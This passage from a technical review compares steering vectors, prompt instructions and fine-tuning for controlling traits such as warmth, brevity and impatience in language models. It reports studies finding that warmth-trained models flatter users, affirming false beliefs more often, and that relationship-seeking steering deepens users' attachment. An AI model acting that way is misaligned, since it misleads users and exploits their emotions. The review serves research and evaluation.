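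Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) make a similar separation in their study of warmth, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They collected 1,617 real conversations with chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer while keeping their content, and fine-tuned five assistant models on the rewritten conversations. Fine-tuning changes the models' weights, so this is not decoding-time steering, but it shows that making a model warmer can make it less reliable.

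The warm models made more errors than the originals on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the later version in *Nature*, gives an example. Most models reject the myth that coughing stops a heart attack, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

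Fine-tuning in any style can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models' replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against the originals' 877, but after adjusting for length the warm models still made 7.0 points more errors. Prompts that asked for warmth also raised errors, though by smaller and less consistent amounts. These checks are good evidence that the extra errors come largely from warmth and not from fine-tuning in general.

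Standard tests would not have revealed the problem. The warm models scored about the same as the originals on general knowledge and school maths, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often.

It is less clear that every warm assistant must have this drawback. People often soften unwelcome truths to be kind, and a model trained on warm replies may learn that habit along with the tone. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, raise the same question about safety, asking whether warmth itself or the choice of training examples makes models easier to manipulate into harmful answers.

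Steering can also harm users in ways that take weeks to appear. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a steering vector to vary how strongly an assistant sought a relationship with the user. Signs of this trait included humour, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience. They made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, with steering strengths from −1 (cold and formal) to 1. In a preliminary study, 297 people perceived the trait increasing steadily with steering strength, while their ratings of coherence showed no significant linear trend. This is reassuring, but a test for a linear trend would miss equal losses of coherence at both ends of the range.

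In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but no more helpful. Appeal peaked at a steering strength of 0.5 and fell at 1. Damaged text may explain the fall in perceived anger at the highest strength, but the drop in appeal more likely came from people disliking so much of the trait.

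The appeal of the relationship-seeking versions faded faster than users' attachment to them. These versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet their users reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would come to want the assistant more while liking it less. After four weeks, the trait had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. A single-session test would have shown the assistant's appeal at its highest and little of the attachment.

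Turning the trait all the way down also had a drawback. Among participants who chose to say goodbye to the assistant at the end of the trial, 15.8 percent of those at a strength of −1 felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 percent at the other strengths.

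## How does steering compare with instructions and fine-tuning?

A developer who wants a brief assistant can write "be brief" in the prompt or, if they can train the model, fine-tune it to be brief by default. Steering with a vector is worth its side effects only if it does something these two options can't. On single replies, a good instruction usually does at least as well. Steering works best in long conversations, where the effect of instructions tends to weaken.

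The options also make different demands on the developer:

| | Instruction | Fine-tuning (whole model or adapter) | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed | None, or a few in the prompt | Often thousands | From a few pairs to a few hundred |
| Extra work per reply | The model reads the instruction | Little or none | One small addition per token at each steered layer |
| Access needed | Any chat service | The weights, or a provider's training service | The activations |
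| Changing the level | Rewrite the words | Retrain, unless the training included levels | Change one number |

### Single replies

The best-known comparison is *AxBench*. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make two Gemma 2 assistants work each one into answers to ordinary requests. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

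score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency),

so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives zero overall.

Instructions averaged 0.89, the best form of fine-tuning 0.74 and LoRA adapters 0.62. The best steering vector, trained on examples, averaged 0.54, and vectors made with the basic method of subtracting one average from another averaged 0.24. Instructions also gained more from a larger model. With steering at layer 20 in both models, the trained vector's score rose from 0.51 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 0.63 on the 9-billion-parameter one, while the score for instructions rose from 0.73 to 1.08.

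These results are only indirect evidence about conversational traits, because most of the concepts concern what an answer mentions, and many are tied to particular words. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, found that it makes a large difference whether a target is tied to particular words. They tested targets at three levels of detail. In one example, the broad target is to be more redundant, the middle one is to restate each point at once in other words, and the narrow one is to include the characters "(i.e.,". The table gives scores from 0 to 4, again harmonic means, for language features on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

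| Method | Broad target | Middle target | Narrow target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.38 | 1.14 | 0.15 |
| Instruction | 2.72 | 3.03 | 3.21 |
| Instruction with three examples | 2.60 | 3.14 | 3.19 |
| Vector from subtracting averages | 2.98 | 2.78 | 0.14 |
| Trained vector | 2.82 | 2.16 | 2.00 |

Both vectors beat the instructions on the broad target. The simple vector failed completely on the narrow target, presumably because it shifts a general tendency and can't specify an exact string. Verbosity, warmth and impatience are broad targets, so steering should suit them better than *AxBench* suggests. But the advantage is not reliable. On Llama 3.1 8B, an instruction with three examples scored higher than steering even on the broad language features (3.20 to 2.85), and instructions scored higher overall on all three models tested.

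Better-built vectors can close the gap. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's activations with and without an instruction and found that the instruction changed them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. An ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard everywhere. They therefore let the activations set the strength:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v,

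where h is the list of activations, v the steering vector and α the overall control strength. Training sets v, w and b so that the steered activations resemble those under the instruction. Wherever w · h + b is negative, the program adds nothing.

Applied at every layer, this method outscored instructions on both *AxBench* models, by 0.87 to 0.73 on the smaller and 1.12 to 1.08 on the larger. On the smaller model, the answers became noticeably less relevant to the request. Heyman and Vandeputte also steered three assistants towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and compared the methods at equal coherence. On a scale from 0 to 100, trait scores were 29 to 35 with a simple vector, 72 to 96 with an instruction and 84 to 96 with the new method. The training examples for these traits were replies that the assistant had written under an instruction, excluding those where the instruction had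 failed. The vector is in effect trained to reproduce the successful results of a prompt, so a developer still has to write a good prompt first.

Combining instructions with steering can work better than either alone. On a test of following formatting instructions, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model complied 85.7 percent of the time with the instruction alone and at most 71.9 percent with the new steering method alone. Combining the instruction with a single-layer version of the method raised compliance to 93.1 percent, with almost the same coherence.

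Another rebuttal of *AxBench* concerns sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to split activations into many candidate features without labels. Sparse autoencoders scored 0.17 in the original test, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that these networks come close to LoRA if labelled examples guide the choice of feature. LoRA was well behind instructions in the original test.

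### What each method does to accuracy

In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared examples in the prompt, a LoRA adapter and a steering vector as ways of giving an assistant a Big Five trait. (The study is also listed as *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models*.) A classifier scored the trait from 0 to 1. The researchers also measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents. The table shows their results averaged over the five traits.

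| Model | Method | Trait change | MMLU (points) | GAIA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | Examples in the prompt | +0.69 | −7 | +8 |
| | Adapter | +0.74 | −7 | −6 |
| | Steering vector | +0.39 | −26 | −7 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | Examples in the prompt | +0.65 | −2 | −2 |
| | Adapter | +0.75 | −1 | +2 |

Steering produced the smallest trait change and by far the largest loss on MMLU. Steering towards agreeableness lowered accuracy by 45 points. A model this small is unlikely to have started above 70 percent, so it probably ended below the 25 percent expected from guessing. This suggests that it often stopped giving usable answers.

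Handa and colleagues conclude that adapters produce the strongest traits but reduce task performance, while examples in the prompt reduce it only slightly. Their averages only weakly support the claim about adapters, because the adapter and the examples each lowered Gemma's MMLU score by 7 points. The 8-point gain on GAIA from adopting a personality is also doubtful. The researchers ran each test once, on part of the questions, so differences of a few points may be noise. They report no steering results for Llama.

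The adapters and examples also changed different traits. On Gemma, the adapter raised agreeableness by 0.97 and the examples by only 0.50. None of the methods raised openness by more than 0.24, probably because both assistants already sounded open.

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how the researchers built their vectors. Handa and colleagues subtracted averages, the method that did badly in *AxBench*, while Heyman and Vandeputte trained theirs. Results also depend on how broad the target is and how well the model follows instructions. Today's leading assistants follow instructions far better than a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, so their single replies are probably harder to improve by steering. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) also reports that prompting did better than steering vectors on a personality test.

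### Do traits last?

None of these tests covers a whole conversation. As a conversation grows, the model may give less and less weight to an instruction at the start of the text.

Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, measured how quickly personas drift. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four judge models rated the ADHD symptoms visible in those turns from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

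The researchers then tried reminders, each of which the simulated student saw for one reply only.

| Reminder | Final score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences asking the model to remember its persona | 10.6 to 10.9 | 22 to 27% |
| The full persona description again | 12.9 to 13.2 | 35 to 38% |
| An instruction about the behaviours that had changed | 18.9 | 87% |

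Waiting until the trait had faded before sending a reminder worked no better overall than a fixed schedule. Naming the missing behaviours worked far better than a general reminder, but the comparison favoured it because the model that wrote those instructions was given the student's ratings on the same 18 items that decided the final score. There was also no human comparison, and a real student might show fewer symptoms as the conversation moves on.

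An assistant's usual manner is more stable in some kinds of conversation than in others. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), the activations of Qwen 3 32B stayed in the range typical of an assistant throughout conversations about coding and writing, but drifted out of it in conversations about therapy and philosophy. A developer should test whether that manner persists in the kinds of conversation the assistant will have.

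Learned control can also fade. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) describes how personas stored as fixed vectors lost influence as the dialogue grew longer, and how the model drifted back to its generic manner.

### TraitBasis

He, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report the fullest comparison over several turns in *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*. They steered simulated users, not assistants, towards impatience, confusion, scepticism or incoherence. The paper lists all its authors under Collinear AI, so the company was testing its own method, TraitBasis.

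TraitBasis builds its vectors by subtracting averages, and needs four pairs of example responses per trait. One pair was too few, and using more than four didn't improve the results further. Five annotators chose the layer for each trait by reading ten-turn conversations and picking the most clearly steered ones. The simulated user was Llama 3.1 8B.

TraitBasis was compared with three other methods. In the first, GPT-4.1 wrote a detailed description of the user's manner and then played the user. The second fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 13,000 examples covering all four traits. The third used the same Llama model with a separate LoRA adapter for each trait, trained on about 3,000 examples. Because the prompted user ran on a different model, its results reflect the choice of model as well as the prompting.

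Each method produced 240 ten-turn conversations, covering 20 situations, four traits and three intensity levels. For the combination test, every method except the adapters produced another 240 five-turn conversations, each combining two traits. At least three people judged every item.

| Test | TraitBasis | Full fine-tuning | Prompt | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism (Elo rating) | 1,624 | 1,561 | 1,530 | 1,285 |
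| Control: judges identified the more intense user | 97.5% | 95.0% | 75.0% | 68.8% |
| Stability: trait faded | 22.9% | 65.7% | 94.3% | 86.0% |
| Stability: trait stayed the same | 24.8% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Stability: trait grew stronger | 52.4% | 29.4% | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Combination: judges named both traits | 62.5% | 51.9% | 37.9% | not tested |

The judges rated realism by choosing which of two conversations showed the trait more realistically. TraitBasis scored 63 points higher than fine-tuning, which means the judges would prefer it about 59 percent of the time. This lead is uncertain because each rating has a margin of error of more than 40 points. A judge model (Claude Sonnet 4) ranked fine-tuning first instead.

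The control test compared a low-intensity user with a high-intensity one in 80 pairs per method. TraitBasis got 78 right and fine-tuning got 76, so they practically tied, and both did much better than the prompt. The test left out the medium level, so it can't show whether the three levels are evenly spaced.

The stability results are the strongest argument for steering. When judges compared the user's first four turns with the last four, the prompted user's trait had almost always faded. But TraitBasis did not hold traits steady either, because the trait grew stronger in just over half of its conversations. He et al. consider this realistic, since an impatient customer may well get angrier, but it is an error if the tester asked for medium impatience throughout.

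Traits produced by an adapter faded in 86 percent of conversations, even though an adapter, like a steering vector, acts on every token. This counts against the usual explanation that steering persists because the program adds the vector at every token. The fine-tuned users received the requested trait and level through the system prompt, which may be why their traits faded much as the prompted user's did.

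Steering's advantage also shrank on another model, Qwen3-8B. Traits faded in 63 percent of conversations steered with TraitBasis and 73 percent of those with full fine-tuning, so steering no longer prevented most of the fading.

In the combination test, one trait often masked the other when both were prompted. With prompts for impatience and incoherence, judges detected impatience in every conversation and incoherence in 2.5 percent. With TraitBasis, they detected impatience in 95 percent and incoherence in 42.5 percent, although He and colleagues describe the method as consistently balanced. Fine-tuning did better on incoherence, at 52.5 percent. Adding the vectors worked well for impatience and scepticism, and judges detected each trait in 80 percent of conversations.

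The judge model reversed the ranking. It identified both traits in 70 percent of the conversations generated with the prompt and 22 percent of those generated with TraitBasis. He et al. argue that it favored conversations with explicit keywords, such as those in which a user says they are impatient. If they are right, the studies that used only a model to judge replies may also have overestimated how well prompting works.

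### Do difficult users make agents fail?

He and colleagues then used their simulated users to test AI agents. Their new benchmark, τ-Trait, adds telecom and telehealth tasks to τ-Bench, in which an agent serves airline and retail customers by looking up and changing records. The table shows the percentage change in each agent's success rate when the simulated user had a trait, averaged over the four traits.

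| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom and telehealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | −13.2 | −2.1 | −5.5 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7 | −28.1 | −12.8 |
| Kimi K2 | −8.7 | −30.0 | −12.2 |
| GPT-5 | −20.4 | −39.6 | −19.9 |

The largest single drop was 62.6 percent, for GPT-5 with impatient retail customers. The paper's summary figures don't match this table. Its abstract gives an average drop of 4 to 20 percent, and its introduction gives a maximum of 46 percent. The 2025 preprint by He and colleagues gave an average of 2 to 30 percent, which fits the table without GPT-5. All four agents are more than a year old, so newer ones may perform better.

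An agent can fail because it handles difficult people badly or because the simulated user never gives it the information it needs. In one example, a sceptical user at first refuses to give reservation numbers, and Kimi K2 fails a task that it had completed with the ordinary user. A good agent would have persisted. But an incoherent user might state the wrong date, and even a perfect agent would then fail. A tester could tell these cases apart by giving the same messages to experienced human staff and seeing how often they complete the task.

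### Settings that providers offer

Most customers of commercial services have to rely on instructions and the settings the provider offers. The clearest example of a built-in control for a conversational trait is OpenAI's verbosity setting. Explicit instructions about length override it, and OpenAI has not explained how it works.

A hidden instruction or a control setting learned in training would fit that description. A fixed bias towards ending the reply seems less likely, because a user's request for a long answer would not switch it off. These are guesses, but a customer can measure the setting's effect from outside by sending the same few hundred questions at each level and comparing the lengths of the replies.

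Providers also offer presets that set a chatbot's overall manner. Anthropic introduced preset styles for Claude in 2024, including a concise one, and OpenAI introduced preset personalities for ChatGPT in 2025. A preset may be just a stored instruction, so its effect may not last any longer than that of an instruction the customer writes.

For any other trait, the system prompt is usually the best place for an instruction. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes the system prompt as a particularly robust anchor for a persona, but adds that several agent programs have lost the prompt when a user resumed an earlier session. The persona was still in the conversation, but no longer as a system-level instruction. A developer should check that the program sends the system prompt again after every restart.

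### Choosing a method: two cases

Suppose a provider's assistant writes replies that average 200 tokens, and the provider wants 100. The provider should first try a 20-token instruction. The assistant would read 20 more tokens per reply but write 100 fewer, and writing a token usually costs more than reading one. The provider should then compare the length of the first reply with that of the tenth, and check how many useful facts the shorter replies keep compared with a careful editor's answers of the same length. If the replies grow longer again, the program can repeat the instruction every few turns.

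If customers want a choice of response lengths, the provider has good reason to train a length setting into the model, because it already trains the model and can spread the cost over millions of conversations. A steering vector would be a reasonable stopgap during that training, but it would need its own accuracy tests, given Gemma's MMLU results.

The second case is a tester who needs an uncooperative simulated user, one who stays on task in only 68 percent of turns, as in the low-cooperativeness dialogues of Ferreira and colleagues. Writing "be uncooperative" once at the start is a poor choice, because assistant models tend to be cooperative users and the instruction is likely to fade. Instead, the tester can have a program give each turn a 32 percent chance of being off task. When a turn is off task, the program gives the model a new instruction for that turn, such as to ignore the question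 and complain about the app. This works with any chat service, and the instruction doesn't have time to fade because the model uses it immediately.

With 100 ten-turn conversations, the tester can compare the off-task rate in the first four turns with the rate in the last four. Each rate comes from 400 messages, so if the turns are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A fall from 32 to 20 percent would be easy to detect.

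If the simulated user goes off task on schedule but stays polite, a steering vector can supply the hostile tone, provided the tester uses a model with public weights. Because traits often grew stronger with TraitBasis as the conversation went on, the tester should start with a low control strength and also compare the tone of early and late turns. The tester should also read a sample of the on-task messages to check that they still contain the details the assistant needs.
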